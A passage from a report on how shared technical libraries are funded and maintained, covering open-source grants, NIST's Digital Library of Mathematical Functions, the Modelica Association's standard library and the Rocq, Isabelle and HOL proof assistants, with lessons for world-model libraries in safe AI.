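OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, shows how much effort a project can put into looking for money. One of its organisers posted an update on the search while the project was planning its appeal for the end of 2025. The OTF had turned OpenRefine down, and the project had given up on Fidelity because the letter of intent was complicated and the chances were poor. It had applied to the Research Software Maintenance Fund and opened a discussion about applying to FLOSS/fund. It had no other grant in view, so the organiser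 planned to write to individual funders and programme officers next.

Applying for grants can take up much of the time that a small grant pays for. As a rough estimate, suppose an application takes three weeks and one in five succeeds, which is about the ratio of money available to money requested at Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund in 2024. A project then spends 15 weeks on applications for every grant it wins. The fund's minimum contract of €50,000 pays for five to six months of work at Rust's rates, so applying takes more than half as much time as the contract pays for. For a €500,000 contract, the figure is about 6%. Projects can save time by reusing parts of an application, but small libraries will still gain little from small grants.

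The agency tells applicants to expect about six months between applying and starting work, even without a budget crisis. That wait is tolerable for a planned improvement but too long for a library whose proofs have just stopped working. Grantees then submit progress reports, invoices and a final report. In the pilot they also filled in time sheets, which one grantee called "definitely a pain".

### When the contract ends

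Some people object that paying a few maintainers will drive away the volunteers who work beside them. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued similarly in 1970 that paying blood donors would discourage people from giving blood for free. Developers of Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, argued bitterly about this in 2006, when a group of them raised money to pay two release managers to work full time for a month each. Other developers resented this, and some cut back their own work. The release due that December came out the following April, though Debian releases had been late before.

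Some evidence comes from GitHub Sponsors, which lets people pay developers monthly or once. By March 2026 more than 49,000 developers could receive money this way, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026). *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) compares developers' activity before and after sponsorship. Their commits rose briefly, but sponsorship then slightly inhibited the longer trend. Pay may have replaced enthusiasm, or a burst of effort may just have worn off. The effect was small compared with that of developers' own habits, since past activity accounted for more than 80% of the variation. The study does not cover people who received no money, who were the source of Debian's trouble.

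There is very little evidence about that second group. Domenech Burin's estimate of the effect on contributors is close to zero, but it is so imprecise that a fair number of volunteers could have left without the study detecting it. One project in the German pilot spent its money on junior developers, while its senior people continued to work unpaid. The risk of resentment is probably real but manageable if the volunteers have a say in who gets paid. Rust's funding team draws its members from the project, and it chose a flat rate partly so that nobody would earn more by negotiating better.

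The more common problem is that the money runs out. A short grant suits a job with an end, such as resolving the 122 known bugs in curl, which a German contract paid for. A similar contract could pay for moving a library of world models to a new version of its proof assistant, or for a battery engineer to recheck the efficiency figure. But such work will need repeating when the assistant's developers release another version or manufacturers change the cells again. New maintainers also need time to learn a codebase and earn the other maintainers' trust, as Beránek points out, so a six-month contract may expire just as a newcomer becomes useful. The Sovereign Tech Fund admitted in its pilot report that funding of this kind can only begin to lay the foundation for long-term finances. Rust's first residents are funded for a year and will learn in the summer of 2027 whether the donors have paid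 for another.

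## NIST: a public agency that keeps reference data and formulas

A government agency can hire maintainers as permanent staff, so they don't have to worry about what happens when a one-year grant ends. Paying them out of taxes also deals with free riding, since a firm can't refuse to pay its taxes because other firms are paying theirs. NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, has kept mathematical reference material since 1938, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards.

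### From hand-made tables to a website

The work began as unemployment relief. A New Deal agency ran the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, paying mathematicians and a large staff of human calculators to compute tables of logarithms, trigonometric functions and the like. The project had issued 37 volumes by 1946, according to *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, NIST's official history of the book that followed.

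In 1952, Milton Abramowitz, who had helped plan the tables, proposed collecting the most useful ones in a single volume, together with formulas. The book would mainly cover "special functions", which turn up so often in physics and engineering that mathematicians have given them names. Bessel functions, for example, describe how a drumhead vibrates. The National Science Foundation (NSF) helped pay for the book, and work started in December 1956. Abramowitz died of a heart attack in July 1958, with 12 chapters finished. His deputy, Irene Stegun, completed the book, which came out in 1964 and ran to 1,046 pages.

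The handbook was the bureau's most popular publication. The government sold more than 150,000 copies, and commercial publishers sold several times as many. In the mid-1990s authors cited it about once every hour and a half of the working day, but by then it was badly out of date. More than half of it consisted of numerical tables that computers had made almost useless. The bureau was a permanent agency and kept the book in print for 35 years, but later printings only corrected mistakes. Lozier (1999) pointed out in *The DLMF Project* that the bureau had never revised the book, despite decades of new mathematics.

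NIST staff began planning a successor in 1996. They wrote to 367 scientists, and the 46% who replied were all in favour. Lozier expected to have everything on the web by September 2003, but NIST did not release the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) until May 2010. It has 36 chapters and more than 8,000 equations. It is free to read online, and Cambridge University Press publishes a printed version.

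### How NIST makes a chapter

According to Lozier, four principal editors ran the project, and ten unpaid associate editors advised them on what to cover and whom to ask. The principal editors then chose an author for each chapter, usually from outside NIST. Each author signed a contract, surveyed some 40 years of research and received the final payment only after meeting all the contract's terms. Frank Olver, the mathematics editor, drafted a sample chapter to show the others what NIST wanted.

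A second expert, the validator, checked the chapter independently, also under a paid contract. The 1964 handbook had no validators, and Lozier was certain they would have prevented some of its errors. Chapters went back and forth between author, validator and editors, some through nine drafts, according to NIST's *Mathematical Introduction* to the library. NIST staff converted the finished chapters into web pages, linked the symbols to their definitions and drew the graphs.

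Schneider, Miller and Saunders (2018) explain in *NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* that the staff computed every value plotted in the library's graphs by at least two methods. Their plots of certain Bessel functions exposed inaccurate diagrams in a 1954 paper by Olver. The diagrams, which the 1964 handbook had copied, showed the functions' zeros on the wrong side of the curves that the zeros approach.

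NSF money helped start the project, which hired 29 experts to write the material. NIST has paid for the upkeep since. It received the construction grant and already employed people who could maintain the result, an arrangement that most research software lacks.

Their work is careful and very slow. In 2016 the senior associate editors advised expanding the chapter on orthogonal polynomials, which also meant enlarging the chapter on basic methods. An outside validator finished checking the new text in May 2022. NIST's check took until October 2023, and the text then went out for a final external validation. The revised chapters appeared in March 2024. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a new chapter on polynomials in several variables was in progress. Boisvert and Dienstfrey (2025) report in *Applied and Computational Mathematics Division Summary of Activities for Fiscal Year 2024*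 that it was still waiting for external review at the end of 2024.

NIST also intended to give every formula a proof, a reference to one, or the steps for constructing one. Boisvert and Dienstfrey admit that NIST had not always done so. Staff are now auditing the library equation by equation. When the library had been online for 14 years, two of its 36 chapters had passed the audit and 13 more were being audited.

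### A stray β

One small error shows how corrections work. Equation 14.20.22 approximates a conical function, a kind that physicists use for electric fields around cones. The function depends on a position x and two parameters, τ and μ, and the approximation holds when μ is large. At x = 0 the correct version reduces to

$$\mathsf{P}^{-\mu}_{-\frac12+i\tau}(0)\approx\frac{e^{\tau\arctan\beta}}{\Gamma(\mu+1)\,(1+\beta^2)^{\mu/2+1/4}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\tau}{\mu}.$$

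The library's formula had an extra factor of β in front. With μ = 10 and τ = 1, this made the answer ten times too small. With τ = 0, it made the answer zero, which is plainly wrong. But when τ = μ, β is 1 and the error disappears, so a test with equal values would not have revealed it.

On 18 March 2024 a reader, Tianye Liu, reported the problem. In the procedure Boisvert and Dienstfrey describe, staff track such reports on GitHub, and someone prepares a pull request for other project members to review. The editorial team discusses every change at its weekly meeting and publishes the accepted ones each quarter. The correction came out on 15 June, 89 days after Liu's report, and DLMF's *Errata* (2025) credits Liu. The same release replaced "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" in another chapter, 66 days after a reader noticed the error. It also included a clarification that Scott Glancy, a physicist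 in the same NIST division, had suggested almost ten months earlier.

The corrected equation keeps its number and web address, so a paper that cited it in 2023 now leads readers to the right formula. But anyone who copied the wrong formula into a program that year won't learn of the correction unless they check the equation again.

A formal library would have caught the extra β, because its kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove the false formula. NIST staff and their collaborators have taken a step in this direction with software that translates the NIST library's formulas into the algebra programs Maple and Mathematica, so that they can check all three against one another. Even with a formal library, it would still be worth paying a validator who knows the literature to check the definitions.

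### Free data and data for sale

A separate law, the Standard Reference Data Act of 1968, covers measured quantities. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to provide for collecting, critically evaluating and publishing reference data, and NIST does this work. To evaluate data on a refrigerant's boiling point, for example, a specialist gathers the published measurements, examines how they were made, discards the bad ones and recommends a value with an uncertainty. The Act originally covered only physical and chemical properties. Congress has since extended it to the engineering properties and performance of systems, which probably includes the 0.9 minimum efficiency in the battery model.

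The US government normally has no copyright in what its employees write. The Act makes an exception for reference data and lets NIST set prices that reflect the cost of collecting, evaluating and distributing them. NIST doesn't need the exception for the Digital Library, because its outside authors assigned their copyright to NIST.

NIST charges for only some of its data and software, and it accepts no liability for errors in any of it. The Atomic Spectra Database, which lists the wavelengths of light that atoms emit and absorb, and the Chemistry WebBook, a collection of data on chemical compounds, are free. NIST charges for its library of mass spectra, which laboratories use to identify unknown substances, including illegal drugs. It also charges for REFPROP, a program that calculates how refrigerants and other fluids behave.

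The products NIST sells are club goods, and they sell because the buyers are mostly firms and laboratories for which the fee is small. A REFPROP licence costs a few hundred dollars, much less than the price of a wrongly sized compressor. Even so, the fee leaves room for a free rival, CoolProp, an open-source program that does much of the same job. Ian Bell led CoolProp's development as a university researcher, and later joined NIST and co-wrote the current version of REFPROP.

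### What the upkeep costs

The Digital Library's website served 2.4 million pages to about 494,000 users in 2024. Researchers had cited the library more than 10,000 times in 14 years, according to the National Academies' *Applied and Computational Mathematics Division* (2025), an outside assessment of the NIST division that runs it.

The division had 62 federal employees and a budget of about $20m in fiscal 2024. That is roughly $320,000 per employee, which also has to cover equipment and some of the division's many visiting researchers. Most of the budget pays for work other than the library, including research on quantum networks and simulations of cement. If the library takes the equivalent of three full-time staff, which is only a guess, it costs around $1m a year. That is not much for half a million users, and a public agency can cover it without charging them.

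The division's budget was about $15m in fiscal 2015. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the increase roughly matched inflation.

### How permanent an agency is

Staff told the National Academies' panel that job security was one of the division's attractions. Since the start of 2025, NIST has lost more than 700 jobs, roughly a fifth of the workforce of about 3,400 that Boisvert and Dienstfrey reported.

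The Atomic Spectroscopy Group measures and evaluates the data in NIST's Atomic Spectra Database, which astronomers and fusion researchers rely on. In March 2025 its leader, Yuri Ralchenko, told colleagues that NIST's management planned to abolish the group within weeks because the law did not require its work. Scientists organised a petition against the decision. It is unclear how far NIST carried out the plan, or how many people still evaluate new data for the database.

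The justification is odd, since evaluating reference data is what the 1968 Act requires. But the Act doesn't name any particular database, so managers can close one and still claim to be obeying it. A server can also go on supplying the wavelengths of iron, which don't change, for years after the last person able to judge a new measurement has left. Boisvert and Dienstfrey list several services from NIST's mathematicians, including a guide to mathematical software, that people still use heavily although nobody is actively developing them.

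The Digital Library had staffing problems before the cuts. Barry Schneider, its general editor, died in July 2024, just as Abramowitz had died while running the earlier project. In the 15 months to December 2024, the division lost three permanent employees and six postdoctoral researchers, and gained one postdoc. The library has some protection because much of its expertise is outside NIST. Adri Olde Daalhuis, its mathematics editor since 2012, works at the University of Edinburgh, and four more mathematicians recently agreed to serve as associate editors. They could keep reviewing formulas if NIST stopped supporting the library, but they would need somebody to run the website and the software that builds it.

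Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2018 that NIST was committed to maintaining the library for the long term. The editors kept to their quarterly schedule through March 2025, when they published version 1.2.4. Boisvert and Dienstfrey (2026) reported in *Applied and Computational Mathematics Division Summary of Activities for Fiscal Year 2025* that the division was still working on technical projects at the end of 2025. The Department of Commerce's data catalogue has an entry for the library dated August 2026, but that isn't evidence that anyone is correcting formulas.

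Even a well-staffed federal agency stops most of its work when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such shutdown, NIST posted a notice that it was not updating most of its website and would accept forms but not answer them. A reader who reported an error in a formula would have had to wait for a correction. NIST did keep updating the pages of its laboratory accreditation programme, which does not depend on the annual budget, and of its database of software vulnerabilities, which the government had exempted from the shutdown. An organisation that maintains safety-critical models would want to arrange funding outside the annual budget, an exemption from shutdowns, or both, in advance.

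### From formulas to models that run

NIST also maintains software. The same division maintains OOMMF, a free program for simulating magnetism at very small scales, and the National Academies' panel credits the project with sustaining a user community for two decades. REFPROP is even closer to a library of world models. It contains equations for about 150 fluids, fitted to evaluated measurements and valid only within stated ranges of temperature and pressure. Engineers call it from their own programs. An agency can therefore maintain executable models, at least when a few specialists understand them and the underlying physics stays the same.

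An agency like NIST would find it harder to keep up with changes in formal models. A true statement about Bessel functions stays true, which is why the 1964 handbook was still useful after 35 years without revision. A battery model can be out of date as soon as manufacturers change the cells, and NIST released one version of REFPROP in 2013 and the next in 2018. New releases of a proof assistant can break proofs every few months, and an agency that took 89 days to delete one symbol would struggle to repair them. But some of that delay comes from the quarterly schedule, and a steward could publish urgent corrections at once.

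Paying validators is the NIST practice most worth copying. World models need validators even more than formulas do, because more of their likely errors are in definitions and assumptions. A formal library could also use public, dated errata and permanent equation numbers, and could improve on them. If the corrected formula were a theorem used in other proofs, those proofs would fail as soon as their owners updated, so the owners would learn of the problem without reading an errata page.

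An agency might do best to maintain only the reference data. NIST could evaluate the battery's minimum efficiency, publish it with a temperature range and a version number, and revise it when new measurements came in, while a quicker organisation maintained the equations and proofs. If NIST lowered the minimum from 0.9 to 0.85, the hospital's software could recheck its guarantee the same day. The National Physical Laboratory is an obvious candidate for the same role in Britain, where ARIA's programme is based, though it too depends heavily on government money. Either agency's licence should let others copy the data and continue the work, in case the agency decides that the law does not require it.

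## The Modelica Association: an industry body with a library of physical components

Engineers who design cars, power stations and heating systems share a library of equations for physical components, including batteries. The Modelica Association, a non-profit incorporated in Sweden, has maintained it for about 25 years. Many of its contributors work for companies that sell competing simulation software. No existing library is closer to the world-model libraries that guaranteed-safe AI would need, but engineers use its components to run simulations rather than to prove theorems about them.

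### From a resistor to a warm battery

Modelica is a language for describing physical systems with equations. Hilding Elmqvist, of the Swedish firm Dynasim, started the design in 1996 as part of a European research project. According to the Modelica Association's *Our Mission*, the developers of seven earlier modelling languages worked on it because engineers could not exchange models without a standard format. In December 1999, after 19 three-day meetings, they finished the first version that engineers used for real applications.

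A slightly simplified resistor looks like this:

```
connector Pin
  Voltage v;
  flow Current i;
end Pin;

model Resistor
  parameter Resistance R;
  Pin p, n;
equation
  p.v - n.v = R * p.i;
  p.i + n.i = 0;
end Resistor;
```

A pin is a connector, the point where one component joins another. It has a voltage v and a current i. The resistor has two pins, p and n. Its first equation is Ohm's law, and its second sets the current entering at one pin equal to the current leaving at the other. When an engineer connects two pins, the software adds an equation that sets their voltages equal and another that makes their currents, marked with the word "flow", add up to zero. The equations don't fix an order of calculation, so the same resistor works whether the engineer knows the voltage and wants the current or the other way round.

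Components for heat work similarly, with temperature in place of voltage and heat flow in place of current. A heat capacitor, which stores heat, obeys

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \dot Q,$$

where C is its heat capacity, T its temperature and $\dot Q$ the heat flowing in. The library's resistor has an optional heat port that passes on the heat it produces, Ri². Suppose a battery pack has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms, a heat capacity of 50,000 joules per degree and no cooling. A current of 50 amps produces 250 watts of heat, so the pack warms by 0.005 °C a second. If it starts at 20 °C, it reaches 35 °C, the upper limit in the hospital's battery model, after 50 minutes.

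A simulation gives that answer for only one pattern of current, but a proof would cover every pattern in which the current never exceeds 50 amps in either direction. The heat is then never more than 250 watts, so the pack cannot pass 35 °C in the first 50 minutes.

### Reviewing simulations and reviewing proofs

The Modelica Association keeps reference results for its libraries so that testers can compare a new version's simulations with them and catch accidental changes. The comparison does not catch mistakes that were already in the reference results or that occur only in cases no test includes. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.UsersGuide.ReleaseNotes.Version 4 0 0* lists a correction to a function for pressure losses in pipes, which had given wrong answers when the loss was proportional to the flow. *Modelica.UsersGuide.ReleaseNotes.Version 4 1 0*, for the next release five years later,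 lists another correction to the same function for the same case. A proof that the function matched its formula would have had to cover that case.

Proofs also need conditions that simulations don't. The library lets a resistor have a negative resistance, which can be useful in a simplified circuit. Such a resistor supplies energy instead of using it up, so a theorem that resistors only turn electricity into heat needs the condition R ≥ 0. A reviewer of a verified library would have to consider whether each condition was strong enough for the proof but weak enough to keep the component useful.

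In early versions of the library, a resistor had a resistance of 1 ohm unless the user entered another value. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.UsersGuide.ReleaseNotes.Version 3 0* explains that most models with a forgotten value would run but give wrong results. The association changed the declarations so that software could warn the user about a missing value. In a proof, an unspecified resistance would remain an unknown, and the theorem would have to hold for every value it might take.

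But version 4.1.0 also corrected the electrical conductivity of a type of magnetic steel, and no proof could have shown that the old number was wrong.

### Who decides what goes in

The association has 32 member organisations and 131 individual members. The organisations include makers of simulation software (such as Dassault Systèmes, Siemens, Wolfram and Modelon), companies that use it (such as BMW, Boeing and Bosch) and research institutes such as the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Members elect the board every two years and ratify the leaders that its projects choose. Changes to the bylaws need two votes, which were about three months apart in 2024. According to a Modelica Association newsletter (2022), members adopted antitrust guidelines that year, a sensible precaution when competitors meet regularly to plan a shared product.

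Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can propose a change to the standard library. Since late 2007 the association has assigned "library officers" to each part of the library, and they make the final decision on changes to that part. Before a release, the officers report the changes to the association's members and offer a test version to anyone interested. The members then vote on whether to release the new version.

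A few people are responsible for much of the library. Altair's *Contact*, a copy of a page from the library's documentation, lists 21 officers for 39 parts of the library and its tests in March 2020. For 31 of those parts, at least one of the officers was Anton Haumer, Christian Kral or Martin Otter. Otter worked at DLR and chaired the association, and Haumer was a consultant.

The library's 3-clause BSD licence lets companies change the library and include it in products they sell. A separate project, led by Hans Olsson of Dassault, maintains the language. Of the 26 publicly listed members of the library project, 20 also belong to the language project, and this overlap probably does more than any rule to keep the library and the language consistent with each other. The association tied the library's version number to the language's until version 4.0.0 of the library, and each release now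 specifies the language version it uses.

### Five years between releases

| | Version 4.0.0 | Version 4.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 4 June 2020 | 23 May 2025 |
| Issues closed, including pull requests | 649 | 560 |
| Pull requests | 432 | 392 |
| Language version | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Do users have to convert their models? | Yes, with a script | No |
| Tools used to test other libraries | Dymola | Dymola, OpenModelica or both |

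Version 4.0.0 of the library removed or replaced parts of many components, so models that used those parts could stop working. The association supplied a conversion script that rewrote users' models for the new version. Testers then simulated 26 other libraries with the old and new versions and compared the results. They ran all the tests in Dymola, which Dassault sells, and five of the 26 libraries were Dassault's own.

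Dassault also supported the release quickly, and by December 2020 Dymola used 4.0.0 by default and converted older models automatically. OpenModelica, a free program from a separate consortium of companies and universities, added support in March 2021. It still could not run the conversion scripts (Modelica Association, 2021), and clocked components, which model digital controllers, were unreliable. Siemens added support in April 2022, except for the clocked components. Two teams with different software may therefore be unable to exchange models for a year or more after a new version of a shared library is released.

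The two leaders of the library project, Thomas Beutlich and Dietmar Winkler, resigned after version 4.0.0. They had worked on the library for several years, and the Modelica Association (2020) reported that nobody had applied to replace them. Otter led the project temporarily while also chairing the association. Francesco Casella, of the Polytechnic University of Milan, leads it now.

A test version of 4.1.0 was ready by March 2024, with about 400 issues fixed, according to the Modelica Association (2024). The association's back office, which the Munich company LTX Simulation runs, had by then set up automatic nightly tests. The final version took another 14 months. The volunteer vacancies probably contributed to the gap between releases, though the association has not said so. Users did not necessarily have to wait for bug fixes, because the project keeps them in a maintenance branch and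 vendors can add them to their products between releases.

The Modelica Association's *Release of Modelica Standard Library Version 4.1.0* (2025) describes the version as backward compatible, so users did not have to convert their models, but warns that its 26 bug fixes may alter simulation results. OpenModelica's developers switched their tests to the new version five days after its release. The weekly report from OpenModelica (2025) shows 77 improvements and 108 regressions (tests that did worse than before) across 28 libraries. OpenModelica's compiler had not changed that week, so the differences came from the libraries or the test settings. Some may be trivial, but a person has to inspect them to find out.

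### Who pays

Individual members pay €20 a year, or €2,620 for all 131. Organisations pay according to how many people they employ. The larger contribution is their employees' time. If each of the 392 pull requests in version 4.1.0 took two days to write and review, the total would be 784 days, or about three and a half years of one engineer's work, which might cost €350,000. Individual fees would raise about €13,000 over the five years those pull requests span.

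Altair's copy of the library lists 29 people who wrote parts of it, 12 of whom had worked for DLR, Dassault or Modelon. The others included staff of universities, the engineering company ABB and an American government laboratory. The money that pays for their work never passes through the association's accounts, so the association cannot redirect it when a post becomes vacant.

Sponsors pay for other activities, and they covered the entire cost of the 2021 conference, which was online and free to attend. In 2025 the joint gold sponsors were Dassault, Modelon and the Chinese company Tongyuan, which all sell Modelica software. Charging for services has been harder. The group that runs FMI, the association's standard for exchanging models between simulation programs, decided to charge companies for listing their test results but reversed the decision in 2020.

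European research projects have paid for new standards, and the association has taken on some of the results. One project, EMPHYSIS, developed a way to turn physical models into code for the small computers in cars. It produced a draft standard and 13 prototype tools. When the project ended, 11 of its organisations formed a group within the association to finish and maintain the standard. Seven of them, including Dassault, Modelon and Bosch, joined the group's steering committee. ARIA's programme has no similar body to take over its libraries.

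Even this arrangement has free riders. Dirk Zimmer, who now chairs the association, toured China in May 2025 and came back thinking that the country might have more Modelica users than the rest of the world combined. Engineers there have a Chinese version of the standard library, but only six of the association's 32 member organisations are Chinese. Zimmer wrote in a Modelica Association newsletter (2025) that the association was not well known in China and that some of the work there was fragmented.

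### Free and commercial libraries

The standard library covers the basics, and companies sell more detailed models that use the same connectors. Since version 4.0.0, the standard library has included simple battery models by Haumer and Kral. Modelon sells a library that also models how batteries age, and the carmaker Rimac uses it. This division would be awkward for safety cases, because a hospital that relies on a battery for eight years needs to know how it ages, but a regulator may not be able to inspect a model that a company sells.

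Free libraries cover some specialist subjects too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, publishes one for heating, cooling and other building systems. *OpenModelica Status and Directions* (Casella, 2022) reports that the laboratory began working in 2021 with OpenModelica's developers, who aimed to make nearly all of the library's models run in their free program. *Modelica Buildings Library 12.1.0 released* (Wetter, 2025) lists tests with Dymola, OpenModelica and Modelon's products.

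Some free libraries have no laboratory supporting them. In December 2019 the board of OpenModelica's consortium decided to sort free libraries into four classes so that users would know what to expect. One class was for libraries that were still under development or were not properly maintained.

### Why rivals share a library

Companies that sell simulation programs need models for their customers to run, so a good shared library makes all of their programs more useful. A program that cannot run the library is hard to sell to an engineer whose models depend on it. Each company therefore has a reason to test the library with its own program and contribute fixes, whatever its rivals do. Boysel and Lawson found this kind of private benefit among companies that contribute to open-source software. Companies sometimes give away their own libraries for the same reason. In 2022 Wolfram made its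 hydraulics library free for users of its simulation program.

A shared standard also reassures customers that they can change supplier and lets vendors buy from one another. Siemens, for instance, uses Modelon's Modelica compiler in its own product.

Vendors have a stronger interest in compatibility than in accuracy. If a component won't run in one company's program, that company may lose a sale. But every vendor's program will give the same wrong answer if the conductivity of a steel is wrong in the standard library, so none will lose customers to the others. Carmakers and power companies have a better reason to find such errors, but they may correct their own copies without telling anyone. A standards body for safety-critical models would probably need to pay for independent checks of the physics, as NIST does with its validators.

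World-model libraries don't yet have vendors with the same interest. Dynasim was already selling Dymola when Elmqvist proposed Modelica, whereas the main proof assistants are free and ARIA is giving its tools away. Companies could still sell training, support or certification. But an engineer can use a simulation right away to choose a battery, while a safety proof is often mainly for someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer. Until regulators or insurers ask for proofs, few companies will earn enough from verified models to pay staff to maintain them.

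The companies that already sell Modelica software are the most likely early vendors. Their customers have detailed models of real equipment, and some of the companies have begun to sell relevant features. Wolfram's program, for example, checks that units are consistent and lets users attach uncertainties to parameters. ARIA could test the vendors' interest with a small trial. It could pay a team to translate a few standard components, such as the resistor and the heat capacitor, into a proof assistant and prove useful limits on their behaviour. It could then ask the vendors to share the cost of updating the translation when the association next changes the originals.

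## Rocq, Isabelle and HOL: decades of upkeep on academic money

Any team that translated the Modelica components would have to choose a proof assistant and hope that somebody would still be maintaining it in 20 years. Three families of assistants have already lasted longer than that without vendors. HOL and Isabelle began at Cambridge in the 1980s. In 1989, French researchers released the first public version of Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Research grants paid for many of the proofs in their libraries, but the software's maintainers mostly drew salaries from universities, a national research institute or, for parts of the HOL family, companies.

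### Permanent jobs in France

Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, have done most of the work on Rocq for more than 35 years, according to Zimmermann, a core Rocq developer. Many Inria researchers are civil servants, so their jobs don't end when a grant does. Inria's evaluation of a Paris team that worked on Rocq shows that permanent jobs lasted while the team shrank. The team went from 19 members in March 2015, ten of them doctoral students, to 13 members four years later, four of them doctoral students. But it still had seven permanent researchers and lecturers, and it had gained a permanent engineer.

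Rocq's core team now has 12 members, and 14 people work on packaging and distribution, according to Rocq's list of its teams. At least four people are in both groups.

Inria also hosts a consortium meant to spread the cost. The Rocq Consortium's *Sustaining the evolution of Coq while giving a voice to stakeholders* says that French academic institutions have paid for Coq's development "almost exclusively", and invites users elsewhere to donate, join or buy support. Members and subscribers help decide what some of the engineers work on. In an undated price list from the Coq Consortium, academic partners with 21 or more users paid €12,500 a year for 50 hours of an engineer's time, or €250 an hour. The list named six partners, including researchers at Princeton, MIT and Yale. If all six had bought this package, the largest, the consortium would have received €75,000 a year.

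That is well short of one salary. The OCaml Software Foundation's *January 2026 update* (2026) estimates that an experienced engineer costs about €200,000 a year in many parts of the world, or €125 an hour for 1,600 hours of work. At that rate, each hour of support the consortium sold would have paid for one more hour of general upkeep. The six partners together would have funded 300 hours of upkeep, a little over two months' work.

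The core team releases a new version of Rocq about every six months. A separate team then produces the Platform, which bundles Rocq with tested libraries and provides installers for the main operating systems. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (Palmskog, Tassi and Zimmermann, 2022) explains how this arrangement began. The core team used to build the installers itself, but few of its members had the skills or motivation to fix them. By January 2021 the build scripts had stopped working, and the Platform's installers took over. Inria later created a post for work on the Platform, which was advertised to Rocq's users (Tetley, in *[Job Offer] Production Engineer for the Coq Platform*).

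### Cambridge, Munich and one independent engineer

Isabelle has never had an institution like Inria to employ its developers. Lawrence Paulson created it at Cambridge in 1986 and stayed there for the rest of his career. Tobias Nipkow led a group at the Technical University of Munich whose doctoral students often became Isabelle developers. Makarius Wenzel added Isabelle's language for readable proofs in 1999 and has been its main engineer for many years. The two universities paid their professors to teach and do research, and the professors maintained Isabelle alongside those duties.

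In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl counted about 15 active maintainers in September 2025 with the right to change Isabelle's main distribution. Some parts depend on a single person. Isabelle runs on the Poly/ML compiler, which David Matthews created and still maintains. In July 2026 Matthews and one colleague finished raising Poly/ML's normal memory limit from 16 to 32 gigabytes because the largest proof projects needed it.

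The best-known grant for Isabelle was ALEXANDRIA, which the European Research Council funded from 2017 to 31 August 2023. The project's own summary gives the total award as €2.4m, or about €400,000 a year. Paulson's project page, *ALEXANDRIA*, lists four postdoctoral researchers, who worked with him and several associated colleagues. The team formalised a good deal of advanced mathematics, including schemes, which are basic to modern algebraic geometry, and Roth's theorem about evenly spaced numbers. They also built a search engine for Isabelle's libraries. In *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, Paulson (2023) writes that the six years of work convinced him that existing tools can handle even the most advanced results.

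The project added material that somebody has to maintain, and its funding ended in 2023. Its proofs still work because the researchers put them in a shared archive whose maintainers repair them.

### HOL4 and HOL Light

The HOL family has had even fewer maintainers. Mike Gordon developed the original system at Cambridge to verify computer hardware. Its main descendant, HOL4, has depended for many years on a handful of developers. They include Michael Norrish, who worked for Australian research institutes and then the Australian National University, and Konrad Slind, who moved from academia to the aerospace company Rockwell Collins. Magnus Myreen's group at Chalmers University in Sweden uses HOL4 for CakeML, a verified compiler, so it has its own reason to keep HOL4 working.

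John Harrison wrote HOL Light in the 1990s and continued to develop it while working for Intel, where he used it to verify floating-point arithmetic. He later joined Amazon Web Services, which uses it to verify cryptographic code. Both companies supported HOL Light because they needed it for their own products.

HOL Light is a small system, but by Eberl's count its users had proved 89 of the theorems on a well-known list of 100, compared with 92 for Isabelle, 82 for Lean and 79 for Rocq. Its kernel has only about 400 lines of code, so there is little to maintain. But when a company pays the main developer, its needs largely determine which parts get attention, and the developer may change jobs.

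### How an entry gets into the archive

Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004. Anyone can submit a collection of Isabelle proofs, which the archive calls an entry. According to the archive's *Statistics*, the development version had 1,042 entries by 613 authors in November 2026, with about 330,000 lemmas in 5.5 million lines. Eberl had reported 929 entries 14 months earlier.

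A machine first checks that a new submission works with the current release of Isabelle. An editor then claims it and almost always reviews it alone, which takes between a few days and several weeks. The archive's development site lists ten editors, up from the eight Eberl reported. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page, six work at universities in Austria, Britain, Denmark, Germany or the Netherlands. The page lists Nipkow and Paulson under the universities they have retired from. The other two have jobs in industry, Klein at the verification company Proofcraft (he is also at the University of New South Wales) and Andreas Lochbihler at the software company Digital Asset.

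The Archive of Formal Proofs has fairly low requirements for entries. An entry must formalise what its author claims, must not be trivial and must follow the style rules, but it need not be new or important. The Archive's *Entry Submission* page bans the command "sorry", which marks a proof as unfinished. It also bans proofs that rely on variable names Isabelle generates automatically, because those names can change and break the proof. Authors must release their work under a permissive licence and can cite it as a publication.

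Eberl admits that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that every entry formalises what its author claims. The lack of a guarantee may be tolerable for a theorem, since a mathematician can read it before using it. A library of world models would need stricter review, because a wrong definition of "usable energy" would pass all the archive's automatic checks.

### "If you break it, you have to fix it"

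The archive's editors do promise that accepted entries will keep working. They keep two versions of the archive. The public one matches the latest stable release of Isabelle, and maintainers continually update the other to match Isabelle's development version. At each Isabelle release, about every nine months, the updated version becomes the public one. Authors may add to their entries but should not make major changes to existing material, because other entries may depend on it.

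Isabelle's developers do most of the repairs to the archive, although authors agree to maintain their entries or find someone who will. The submission page warns that the developers can't maintain the whole archive. Test machines recheck nearly all the entries after each change to Isabelle, and whoever made a change that breaks an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two. Eberl thinks it would be unrealistic to expect authors to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely. He mentions a proof of the prime number theorem that stopped working because it was outside the archive.

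A small change from July 2026 shows the labour involved. In *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*, Stevens (2026) proposed changing four lines of code so that Isabelle would stop printing an internal name that it could not read back in. Stevens then checked every use of the affected function in Isabelle and the archive. The final proposal also changed two other Isabelle files and two archive entries, and the whole archive passed a test build. This took three days. Wenzel, who is responsible for that part of Isabelle, replied that he was busy and months behind with his email. A test version released 82 days after the first message included more robust printing of such names, probably the same fix.

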